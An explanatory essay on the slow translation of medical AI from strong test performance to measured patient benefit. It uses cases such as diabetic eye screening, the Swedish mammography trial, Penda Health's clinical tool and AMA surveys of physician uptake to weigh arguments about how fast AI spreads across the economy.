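# Medicine's slow use of AI as evidence about how fast AI spreads

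## The claim and the terms it depends on

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of a clinician's work, such as reading a scan, warning that a patient is getting worse, suggesting a diagnosis or writing up a consultation. Its scores on tests of medical skill have risen quickly since about 2012, when a new generation of neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) proved able to recognise images. AI now scores higher than most doctors on many of those tests. Evidence that it makes patients healthier has come much later and is patchy. Some writers on the future of AI expect similar delays in the wider economy. They reason that if a system can match a physician on tests and still take years to help anyone, fast progress in AI laboratories need not bring fast change elsewhere.

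AI has performed strongly in tests of diagnosis. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, which sets several AI agents to work on a case like a panel of specialists, correctly diagnosed 85.5% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Twenty-one practising physicians correctly diagnosed about 20%, though they worked without their usual tools. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, October 2026) reports Microsoft's further claim that one of its tools is more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

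There is much less evidence about patients. In April 2026, the editors of *Nature Medicine* wrote that evidence of value for patients, providers or health systems "remains scarce", as quoted by the news site Futurism. In *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, the cardiologist Eric Topol similarly found very few studies that tested large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, on real patients. This is partly because of what researchers choose to study. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) introduces a review by the ARISE network, a group of Stanford and Harvard researchers who asked where AI improves care outside controlled settings. The review covered more than 500 studies. According to Stanford HAI, nearly half of them posed exam-style questions, while 5% used real clinical data.

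Two exceptions are systems that warn of sepsis, a runaway response to infection that often kills. Sepsis deaths reportedly fell by 18.7% after Cleveland Clinic deployed one system in 13 hospitals, and by 17% after UC San Diego Health deployed the other. Both figures come from deployments, which are weaker evidence than randomised trials.

People draw different conclusions from this record. Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint* summarises an April 2026 article by Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg, who want more trials and suspect that research funding rewards novelty over clinical impact. Topol also wants trials of chatbots, but he complains that hospitals ignore AI for medical images, which trials already support. OpenAI, which sells the models, assumes they are good enough when it writes of a "model-implementation gap" for the health sector to close. In *Have LLMs improved patient outcomes?*,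 Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, cites Topol's review and leans towards no, though the review found only that hardly anyone has checked.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, uses medicine as one of its examples. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects on the economy to take decades.

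### From invention to patient benefit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from laboratory to society into four stages. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as language models, that improve what AI can do. *Innovation* is the development of products that consumers and businesses can use. *Adoption* is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology. *Diffusion* is the broader social process through which adoption rises. For a disruptive technology, diffusion can require changes in the structure of firms, social norms and law.

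An AI tool used in Kenyan clinics illustrates the differences between invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. The invention was a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which on its own does nothing for a clinic. The innovation was AI Consult, a product that Penda Health, a primary care provider in Nairobi, built with the model. It reads a clinician's notes during the visit and flags doubtful diagnoses or treatments against national guidelines. Adoption happened at two levels, because Penda had to decide to install the tool and each clinical officer (a practitioner who sees patients alone, much as a nurse practitioner does) had to decide whether to act on each alert. Researchers call this *assistive use*, because a professional still makes and signs the decision; in *autonomous use* the software would complete the task with nobody reviewing each case. Diffusion, which has barely started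 with one chain of clinics, would mean other providers taking up similar tools and changing their training, supervision and record-keeping to suit.

Michigan Public (2026) described a visit in which AI Consult seems to have made a difference. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a sign of a possible heart defect. She credits the tool with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started the child on medication.

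A story like this cannot settle whether patients do better on average, and none of the four stages covers that, so a fifth term is needed. *Patient benefit* is a measured improvement in health outcomes, as distinct from accuracy, time saved or satisfaction. Researchers can look for it before diffusion, in the first clinics that adopt a product. They did so at Penda, in a trial across 16 clinics. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, clinicians with the tool made better decisions, but short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly. The medical reference service epocrates reports that, among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. That is only about 200 failures, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect in either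 direction, and two weeks is too short to show the benefit of finding a heart defect early. Still, the clinicians' decisions improved and the measured outcome did not, which is why the two need separate terms.

*Deployment* means making a product available to users. It is separate from *intensity of use*, which means how often, and for which tasks, they use it. NDTV's *China Just Let AI Run An Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened* describes an experimental eye clinic in Beijing where the AI scored above 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This means it would rank a diseased eye as more suspicious than a healthy one roughly 93 times in 100. Yet after five months the staff were using it in only 41 of 1,113 examinations, or just under 4%. The researchers then made it faster and cut the number of clicks, and use rose to 23%.

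The *translation gap* is the delay or shortfall between capability shown in tests and benefit to patients. *Friction* is anything other than a lack of capability that causes this gap, such as regulation, liability, payment rules or awkward workflow. The extra clicks in Beijing were friction. If software scores well on old scans but then misses disease in the clinic, the cause is a lack of capability that the test failed to detect, not friction in the hospital.

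### How medicine judges a product

Doctors describe evidence in terms that software companies mostly don't use. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, is a good introduction to these terms because its result sounds different depending on the number quoted. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported on 105,934 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every X-ray. For the other half, AI sorted the X-rays into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and it marked suspicious areas.

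*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom a test catches. Screening had a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. *Specificity* is the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. It was 98.5% in both groups, so screening wrongly flagged about 1.5% of healthy women. Such a result is called a *false alarm*, or false positive.

That sounds negligible until one counts heads. Write D for the cancers that screening finds and I for the "interval cancers", which screening does not find and which come to light before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is then

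D / (D + I).

In the AI group, I was 1.55 per 1,000 women, so a sensitivity of 80.5% means D was about 6.4. Of every 1,000 women, then, roughly 8 had cancer, screening caught 6 or 7 of those cancers, and about 15 healthy women had a false alarm. When a disease is rare, false alarms can outnumber detected cancers even if the test is accurate.

The same calculation for standard screening, where I was 1.76, gives a D of about 5.0. So most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from a drop in cancers that surfaced afterwards. This matters because MASAI's primary *endpoint* was the interval cancer rate. A primary endpoint is the main outcome a trial sets out to measure, and researchers name it in advance so that they cannot pick the most flattering result later. The interval cancer rate with AI-supported screening was 0.88 times the rate with standard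 screening, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of almost a fifth. The trial tested only whether AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse (a "non-inferiority" trial), and it passed. The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* claims more in its title than the numbers support. It also gives a firmer result from earlier in the trial, a 44% cut in workload, which is a gain for the radiologists rather than the patients.

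Even a clear fall in interval cancers would be a surrogate endpoint, meaning a measure that stands in for the outcome of interest, in this case fewer deaths from breast cancer. Research on medical AI relies heavily on surrogate endpoints. For example, Topol counts 44 randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy that together show a substantial advantage in detecting polyps, which is a surrogate for preventing cancer.

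Studies also differ in when they collect their data. A *retrospective* study runs the software on existing records, while a *prospective* study enrols patients first and gathers data as their care unfolds. Retrospective work is quick and inexpensive, but it can mislead badly. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a sepsis predictor from Epic, the maker of hospital record systems, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals and swamped physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gives away the answer in an old record but is useless for a patient nobody has diagnosed yet. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, concludes more generally that benchmarks and test sets can weed out really bad approaches but cannot identify good ones.

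Prospective studies avoid that problem, though many lack a comparison group. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports on 98 patients who talked to Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, before seeing a doctor. Reviewers never had to stop a conversation for safety and flagged one fabricated statement. These findings are useful before wider trials, but the study cannot show that the patients fared better than they would have without the chatbot. A *randomised trial* can, because it assigns people by chance to the new treatment or to usual care, so that no other systematic difference between the groups explains the result. Without random assignment, a hospital that installs a sepsis alarm and sees deaths fall cannot easily tell the alarm's effect from that of better staffing or a milder winter.

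A product can reach the market with little clinical evidence. *Regulatory clearance* is a government's permission to sell it. In the United States, most AI devices get clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through a route called 510(k), under which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Of the authorised AI devices that had clinical studies, 2.4% had randomised trial data, according to Stanford HAI.

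*Reimbursement*, payment by an insurer or a public scheme for using the product, follows separate rules from approval. *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024) explains that approval depends on whether a tool works, not on whether the improvement in care justifies the cost. A hospital can therefore have access to a legal and accurate tool but no obvious way to pay for it.

### The inference in five lines

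With these terms in place, the argument from medicine to the rest of the economy is short:

1. AI reached doctor-level capability.
2. Patient benefit came much later.
3. Friction caused the delay.
4. Other sectors have similar friction.
5. So AI will spread slowly in general.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not lay out the argument this way, and they also rely heavily on the slow electrification of factories. But anyone who cites hospitals as evidence about the whole economy needs something like all five lines, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. Exam-style cases may overstate what the software can do, so doctor-level capability may have come later than reported, or not yet. Patients may have benefited without anyone measuring it. Weak products may explain more of the delay than friction does. Medicine may be unusually regulated and exposed to lawsuits. Even if many sectors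 resemble medicine, the ones that do not may be large enough to determine how fast AI spreads overall, or friction may ease as the systems improve.

The argument also infers slow spread from late benefit, but in medicine AI use has spread even though the benefit has been late. In a March 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, which Topol cites, 72% of doctors already used generative AI for something.

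Much of the interest in the argument comes from people who expect a *takeoff*, a period of very rapid growth in AI capability. They often imagine this happening through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does AI research and each generation of systems helps to build a better one. Because the definition of takeoff covers only capability, it allows for a takeoff in the laboratories while hospital wards go on as before, though whether that could happen depends on friction.

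Narayanan and Kapoor reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, and they hold that AI's effects would stay gradual even if its methods improved arbitrarily fast. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, considers recursive self-improvement a central point of dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that it is not central for them, because better technical design cannot remove limits outside the software. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

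## How long the lag is, and how to measure it

Published estimates of the lag between doctor-level capability and patient benefit range from three to seventeen years, and much of the spread comes from where people start and stop counting.

A researcher could reasonably measure the lag from at least three dates: when a system first matches doctors on stored cases (*test parity*), when it first does well in a prospective study (*prospective accuracy*), or when regulators clear it. The possible end points are further apart. The measurement could stop at first routine use, when a clinic runs the software on ordinary patients outside a study, or when half of eligible providers use it. A stricter researcher would wait for proof that patients do better, or for a visible benefit to the health of a whole population.

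Three possible starting points and four possible endpoints give twelve lags, and the right one depends on the question. The time from prospective accuracy to clearance shows how long regulators take. A forecaster of economic growth mostly wants the time from test parity to use by half of providers, because spending and staffing respond to use whether or not anyone has run a trial. A health minister cares more about how long the technology takes to affect the population.

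A medical technology can also come into wide use before it is shown to work, and if that proof never comes, only the lag to wide use can be measured. Doctors widely gave lidocaine as a preventive treatment after heart attacks for 25 years with no evidence that it worked (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011, *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*). Computer-aided detection, an early kind of software for marking suspicious spots on mammograms, also spread without proven benefit. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) recounts that it won FDA approval in 1998 and spread after Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying for it in 2001, but large studies then found no gain in diagnostic accuracy.

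### Diabetic eye screening, 2016 to 2026

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Regular eye checks catch it early, and screeners already did much of this work from photographs, so the work suited image-reading software. The spread of AI in this screening is also unusually easy to date.

In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on 128,175 retinal photographs that 54 American ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded. They tested it on two further sets, of 9,963 and 1,748 images, treating the judgement of seven ophthalmologists as correct. *Artificial intelligence powers digital medicine* reports a score of 0.97 to 0.99, on the same scale as the Beijing eye clinic's software, which scored above 0.93. This section uses 2016 as the date of test parity.

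IDx-DR, made by another company and since renamed LumineticsCore, was the first product to reach American clinics. It analyses photographs taken in a primary care clinic and reports, without a doctor looking at them, whether the patient should see a specialist. The trial the FDA relied on finished in 2017, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. It involved 900 patients, and *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* gives a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The FDA authorised the system in April 2018, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty.

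Clearance did not settle whether anyone would order the exam or pay for it. The American Diabetes Association's standards of care first supported autonomous AI in 2020. KFF Health News reports that the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which rates US health plans, widened its eye-screening measure the same year to include AI systems. A billing code, 92229, followed in January 2021. Medicare did not pay for the exam before then, according to a study protocol from OHDSI, a research network that pools health records.

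A billing code also lets researchers count. Shah, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US*, looked for 92229 in the records of 62 American healthcare organisations, which included almost five million patients with diabetes. Modern Retina's *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy* gives the results. In 2021 clinics used the code 58 times per 100,000 patients with diabetes, and in 2023 they used it 58.6 times. Over the same period, older remote imaging services grew by 185%. From 2021 to the end of 2023 the AI exam reached 3,440 people, which the article gives as 0.09% of patients with diabetes. (Divided by the full five million it would be 0.07%, so the denominator presumably leaves out people last seen before 2021.)

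The count is imperfect because the 62 organisations are not a sample of the country and the code misses any exam that a clinic did not bill. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, which could well be true, since a clinic can own a camera and rarely use it. But even if the count were too low by a factor of a hundred, AI would still be used for far fewer than half of patients.

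It has also been reported misleadingly. One review, *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, reports that "fewer than 5%" of diabetic patients had AI-based screening. According to Modern Retina, 4.2% is the share who had any of the eye-imaging codes that the researchers looked for, most of which have nothing to do with AI. The review's sentence is literally true but suggests a rate about fifty times too high. Meanwhile, Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI in Ophthalmology*, a report from a 2025 conference, calls this application "one of the most successful" in American healthcare.

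The table gives each lag in years, calculated by subtracting the dates. "So far" marks a lag that had not ended at the last observation.

| End point | From test parity (2016) | From prospective accuracy (2017) | From clearance (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clearance, 2018 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Support in diabetes care standards, 2020 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Billing code, 2021 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Use for half of patients, not reached by end of 2023 | 7 so far | 6 so far | 5 so far |
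| Observed saving of sight, not shown by 2026 | 10 so far | 9 so far | 8 so far |

So the same technology took one year or five, or has not arrived after ten, depending on the measure. A single cell can give little information, as computer-aided mammography shows. Both it and the retinal exam waited three years between FDA approval and Medicare payment. Mammography software spread once Medicare paid for it, but use of the retinal exam stayed flat for at least the first two years of payment.

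No one knows how long the remaining wait will be. New technologies often stay near zero for years before their use climbs, so a straight line through the early figures is a poor forecast. Drawn through the 2021 and 2023 figures, it would take about 166,000 years to reach half of all patients. The climb may already have begun without showing in the usage data, which arrive late. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* stops at 2023 because Medicare had released nothing newer, and OHDSI's protocol runs only to the end of 2024. Neither would include the effect of a change such as the one in Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR*, a 2026 company announcement that clinicians can order a rival AI eye exam from inside Epic's patient records.

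The comparative studies of AI eye screening don't change the bottom row of the table, because they measured surrogates for better sight. A randomised comparison in young people with diabetes, described in the *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*, measured whether patients got their eye exam at all. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* pools six studies of whether patients went on to see a specialist. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes* does cover vision itself, but it is a simulation. It estimates that over five years 1,535 of every 100,000 adults with diabetes would lose some vision under AI screening, against 1,625 under screening by eye care professionals.

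Suppose the simulation is exactly right. To confirm it, a trial would have to detect a difference of 90 people in 100,000. With the usual conventions (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of vision loss, 0.01625 and 0.01535. That comes to about 300,000 people per group, all followed for five years. I doubt anyone will pay for it, and a smaller trial in high-risk patients would answer a narrower question. The lag to proven benefit could therefore stay open indefinitely even if AI screening were saving people's sight.

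### Where the 17 years come from

Long before AI, the usual estimate in medicine was that research takes 17 years to reach practice. Morris and colleagues searched for studies that had measured delays in health research and found 23 papers. Three of their sources had arrived at 17 years by measuring different things.

Balas and Boren, writing in 2000, estimated the time from original research to implementation by adding together studies of different stages. The estimate for one stage was a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range puts their total between 17 and 23 years. Grant and colleagues, in 2003, took five advances in the care of newborn babies and traced the citations back through four generations of papers. Artificial surfactant, which keeps premature lungs open, took 13 years, feeding through a vein took 21, and the other three took 17. Wratschko, in a 2009 book on the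 drug industry, gave 10 to 17 years from a drug's discovery to its sale, with an average of 12.

So seventeen years is a sum in one source, a typical value in another and a maximum in the last. Morris and colleagues wonder whether the agreement is a coincidence, and suggest it may arise because citation indexes, records and memories go back only so far, which limits how long a lag anyone can measure. A 2015 follow-up, *How long does biomedical research take?*, also warns that the shared average hides much complexity.

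An average lag is close to meaningless because individual lags vary so much. In one study the median time from a paper's publication to its use in a British clinical guideline was 8 years, but the range was zero to 49. The electrocardiogram took 306 years, counting from the first relevant publication. In a study of highly cited treatments, the middle half of the lags between first description and first specific use spanned 221 years. Also, only Balas and Boren's estimate ended at implementation. Most of the others ended at a publication, a guideline or market approval, after which doctors may take years to change what they do, or may have changed already.

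The estimated return on medical research depends on the length of the lag. A British study of heart research used a 17-year lag and found that health gains returned 9% a year on the investment. With a lag of 10 years the return was 13%, and with 25 years it was 6%.

More effort can also shorten the lag. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asked why a vaccine might take 17 months when research usually takes 17 years to reach use. The first vaccines were in use by December 2020, within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. But the lag is decades if measured from the early work on messenger RNA, the molecule in several of those vaccines.

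The 17-year figure is an awkward standard for judging whether medical AI is late. If the 17 years ran from test parity, retinal screening would not be due until 2033, and nobody could yet call it late. But Balas and Boren counted from original research, which comes before a system matches doctors, so the comparable wait from test parity should be shorter. Their figure also combines treatments that have little in common with software. It does show that long delays in medicine are older than AI, which modestly supports those who blame friction.

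### Three to five additional years

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, gives a much shorter figure. It says that after healthcare AI reaches human-level diagnostic accuracy in research settings, widespread deployment often takes another three to five years, to allow for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. This figure does not include any further time before patients benefit.

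The Safety Report cites only one source for the range, a 2022 Brookings Institution article by Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis, "Why is AI adoption in health care lagging?", and lists no systems or dates of its own. The article cannot reflect hospitals' experience with today's language models, because most hospitals had yet to try them when it was published.

Retinal screening offers a rough check of the three-to-five-year estimate, which gives 2019 to 2021 if we count from 2016. The exam was legal, recommended and billable by early 2021, so the estimate is about right if "deployment" means making a product available. If "widespread deployment" means that most eligible patients get the exam, the estimate is far off, because almost none of them were getting it even in 2023. Although one case can't refute a claim about what often happens, I would treat three to five years as a rule of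 thumb for getting a diagnostic product onto the market, not as a forecast of when doctors will be using it.

### Problems with recent systems

Even with better definitions, the lag is hard to measure for recent systems, because some have not yet reached routine use. In a hypothetical group of ten tools that all matched doctors in 2020, four reached routine use after two, three, four and five years, and six are still waiting in 2026. The finished lags average 3.5 years, but six of the ten tools have already waited six years, so the median for the whole group must be longer than that, by an unknown amount. Leaving out the tools that are still waiting makes medicine look faster than it is, while counting them as failures could make it look too slow.

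Statisticians call such observations *censored* and handle them with the same standard methods they use for patients who are still alive when a study ends. These methods need a full list of the systems that started, including the obscure ones. The FDA's list of authorised devices is the obvious candidate, but it omits everything that stalled before clearance.

The problem is acute for language models. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so by October 2026 no completed lag measured from its release can be longer than about three and a half years. This limit alone will make any average of completed cases look short.

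Without a full list of cases, people argue from the ones they remember, and spectacular failures are easy to remember. Epic's sepsis predictor is often cited in discussions of medical AI because it went wrong in hospitals that were already using it. It is good evidence that using a tool can fail to bring benefits, but it is a poor example of slow adoption. A tool that worked and spread quietly would attract much less comment. The older research on lags has the opposite bias. Several of the studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed started from an established treatment or a famous paper and worked backwards, so they left out ideas that were never adopted. Retinal screening is also a selected case, because people write about it for being the first of its kind.

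The last difficulty is that the software changes in the time it takes to test it. The Penda trial in Nairobi tested a tool built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the trial's results appeared in 2026, when GPT-4o was more than a year and a half old. The trial was careful, but by then a new buyer would probably have chosen a different model. Whether the result applies to newer models depends on why patients' outcomes did not change. If GPT-4o gave poor advice in the cases that mattered, a newer model might do better. If the clinics lacked the drugs or specialists to act on good advice, or if 14 days was too soon to see a difference, a newer model would probably have produced the same result.

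Some of this delay would remain even if all hospitals and regulators moved quickly, because trials have to wait for patients' outcomes. Penda's researchers needed to follow each patient for only two weeks. The Swedish breast screening trial counted interval cancers, which takes up to two years per woman, so no trial with that outcome can report in full on software less than two years old.

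## How quickly medicine has taken up AI

Doctors have started using AI without waiting for the trials. The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US physicians, first surveyed them about AI in 2023, when 38% used it. Its headline figure for early 2026 was 81%. The AI eye exam has spread more slowly, and had reached hardly any American patients with diabetes by the end of 2023. Whether medicine is slow to adopt AI therefore depends on which uses one looks at and how one defines use.

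### What the 81% contains

AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) polled 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February. The question about AI use listed 17 tasks and asked which ones the physician currently incorporates into practice. Of the 1,342 who answered it, 72% picked at least one task, and another 9% did not know which AI tools their practice offered. The AMA adds these two groups to get 81%, which it labels "any awareness or use". Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, omits the label and says that 81% use AI in their practices. TechTarget reported the 72%, which is the better figure for use.

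The trend needs the same correction, because AMA (2025) counted physicians who answered "unsure" as users. Physicians could not give that answer in 2023. The AMA added it in November 2024, and 18% chose it. Counting them as users produced a rise from 38% to 66%, and AMA (2025) called the fall in non-users "unusually fast for healthcare technology adoption". The 2026 report excludes them and puts the 2024 figure at 48%. The share of physicians naming an actual use therefore rose from 38% to 48% in the first 15 months and to 72% in the next 14.

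Part of the later rise may come from doctors learning which AI tools they already had, since the unsure group shrank from 18% to 9%. Even if all nine points came from doctors who now named a use but hadn't changed how they worked, 15 points of real growth would remain. The AMA also lengthened its list from 15 tasks to 17 and began to include partly completed questionnaires, so it warns against strict comparison between years. Participation was voluntary, and doctors who like AI may have been more likely to respond. The rise still seems rapid after allowing for these problems.

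The overall figure combines very different tasks. These are the shares of all responding physicians who reported each one:

| Task | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising medical research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Documenting billing codes, charts or visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Summarising a patient's chart | 8% | 12% | 28% |
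| Drafting replies to patients' messages | – | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

The average physician reported 2.3 of the 17 uses in 2026, up from 1.1 in 2023. The seven uses in the table account for about 1.8 of the 2.3. The other ten account for the remaining 0.5, an average of roughly 5% of physicians per use.

### Notes and reference chatbots

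An *ambient scribe* records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the visit note, which the doctor edits and signs. The AMA does not count scribes separately. Its two closest categories, at 28% and 30%, overlap and include software that does not record the conversation.

Hospitals appear to be well ahead of their doctors in adopting AI scribes. Beger's blog post *The Adoption Problem Is Solved* cites a survey of 43 health systems, all of which reported "adoption activity" with scribes by late 2024. That phrase could include a trial in a single clinic, and 43 members of one network are not a representative sample of the country. The two surveys are still compatible, because a health system can buy a scribe for all its doctors, or test one with a few, while most of them keep typing their own notes.

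Reference chatbots, which answer a doctor's questions from the medical literature, have spread fastest. Use of AI for research summaries tripled in 14 months, to 39%. Companies report higher figures. OpenEvidence, which makes one of these tools, estimates that 40% of US doctors use it every day (O'Reilly 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). According to Beger, 65% of physicians have adopted one free tool.

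The claim that 40% of doctors use a single product daily is hard to reconcile with the AMA's finding that 39% report using any AI to summarise research, at any frequency. The AMA's figure would be too low if some doctors look up drug doses with AI but don't think of that as summarising research, as may be the case. It is still the safer guide, because the AMA asked physicians of all kinds the same question and does not sell the tool, although its journals license their articles to OpenEvidence.

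The AMA's figures show how many doctors use AI for a task, but not how often. A doctor who consulted a chatbot twice last month counts the same as one who consults it for every patient. The AMA does report how often doctors use AI outside work (35% daily and 77% at least weekly), but those figures include customer service bots and AI-assisted web searches.

Beger says the reference tool spread quickly because it is free and US clinicians can use it with only the identification number they all have. Nobody has to approve a budget or run a training programme. This explains well why one kind of tool spread, but it does not justify the post's title, because the same doctors work in hospitals where other kinds of AI have hardly caught on.

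These free tools also make job advertisements a poor measure of AI adoption today. In their 2022 Brookings article, Goldfarb and Teodoridis used hospitals' job advertisements as evidence that health care lagged in adopting AI. Counting adverts for people with AI skills made sense when using AI meant hiring specialists to build it. Hospitals don't need to hire anyone for a doctor to use a free chatbot, or to rent an AI scribe. The article may well have been right about its own time, but a similar count today would miss most of the uses in the AMA's table.

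### Prediction models in hospitals

Surveys of doctors are a poor way to count the models that hospitals use to predict sepsis or other problems. The hospital installs the model in its record system, and the doctor may see only an alert that doesn't show whether AI or a simple rule produced it. When the AMA asked physicians in November 2024 whether they used clinical AI tools in their practice, 32% were certain that they did, 26% were certain that they did not, and the rest, about four in ten, were guessing or did not know.

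Predicting health risks is one of the ten tasks that average about 5% in the 2026 survey. Among physicians who considered it relevant to their work, 41% said they were using it or expected to by the end of the year. The models probably affect far more doctors than either figure reflects, since Cleveland Clinic put a sepsis alarm into 13 hospitals with one decision.

Intensity of use is also harder to define for these models than for a chatbot. Once a hospital switches one on, it can score every patient around the clock, which would count as full use even if nobody read the scores. The clinically relevant measure is how often staff change what they do because of an alert, and measuring that requires a study inside the hospital.

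### Cleared devices and billed services

The number of AI devices the FDA has authorised is the most quoted sign of progress in medical AI. The FDA last updated its list of them on 4 September 2026, according to its notices page, *CDRH New*. Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, found 1,614 devices on the list, up from 1,451 a year earlier. The FDA authorised 18 in 2016, 114 in 2020 and 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for about three quarters of the total (1,230).

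The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices leaves out the kinds of AI that doctors have taken up fastest. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) found no sign in June that the agency had authorised any generative AI device, and Mesko found none in September. These tools are missing largely because the 21st Century Cures Act excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software for a clinic's administration is exempt. Some software that advises clinicians is also exempt, on conditions that include letting clinicians check the basis of each recommendation themselves. A company can therefore sell an AI scribe or a reference chatbot that never appears on the list.

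Insurance claims give some idea of how much AI devices are used once they are authorised. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched the claims of almost 16 million American adults with private insurance for billing codes that cover AI software. They found 14,133 uses between 2018 and 2023, in the care of 8,272 people, or about one adult in 1,900. Annual use grew about twentyfold, from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023. Three quarters of the uses were of one service, which estimates from a CT scan how well blood flows through the arteries of the heart.

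Medicare claims show a similar pattern but faster growth. Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* reports that radiologists billed Medicare for 1,507 AI services in 2018 and 53,586 in 2023. Medicare refused 36,572 of the 2023 claims, or 68%. The article gives 52.6%, the rate for all six years combined. The heart scan again dominated, making up 91% of the services Medicare paid for.

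Mesko's yearly totals add up to roughly 865 AI devices authorised by the FDA by the end of 2023. Morton describes a study that found 23 AI services that Medicare had approved for payment at any time since 2018. Most of the devices therefore had no billing code of their own, and a hospital could use them constantly without that use appearing in the claims. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method can miss AI built into a scanner or installed on a hospital's own computers. *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* lists only two machine-learning products with permanent billing codes, the heart scan and the autonomous eye exam.

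Insurance claims give only a low minimum estimate of how much imaging AI is used. They do show that even among the services doctors can bill for, one accounts for most of the activity. A count of devices would miss this because it gives every device equal weight.

National billing figures can also reflect what happens in very few places. A billing code for AI that looks for signs of a weak heart in an electrocardiogram took effect on 1 January 2023. By the end of that year, almost 40,000 Medicare patients had received the service. Only one other AI service in Medicare had reached more patients since 2018. Manatt attributes this mainly to a clinical trial at the Mayo Clinic. If that is right, the figure is evidence of how fast one large institution can move, but weak evidence of how fast American cardiology is adopting AI.

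### AI without a doctor in between

Autonomous diagnosis is the clearest case of slow uptake, since billing for the AI eye exam stayed flat from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that the FDA cleared a second system, EyeArt, in 2020, so a lack of competition does not obviously explain the slow uptake.

Patients, by contrast, use chatbots that no regulator has cleared for diagnosis, and nobody with medical training reviews the answers. Doctors still believe the practice is common. In the AMA survey, 30% of physicians thought that more than half of their patients were probably using AI. Only 8% said that more than half of their patients had told them they used it, and 29% had never had a patient mention it. The estimates of patient use are guesses by doctors who say they seldom hear about it, so a survey of patients would be much better evidence. The estimates also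 count a patient who asks about a headache once the same as one who takes every test result to a chatbot.

About two thirds of physicians want patients to use AI, at least sometimes, for questions about medicines and their side effects. But 49% would rarely or never want patients to use it to interpret pathology results.

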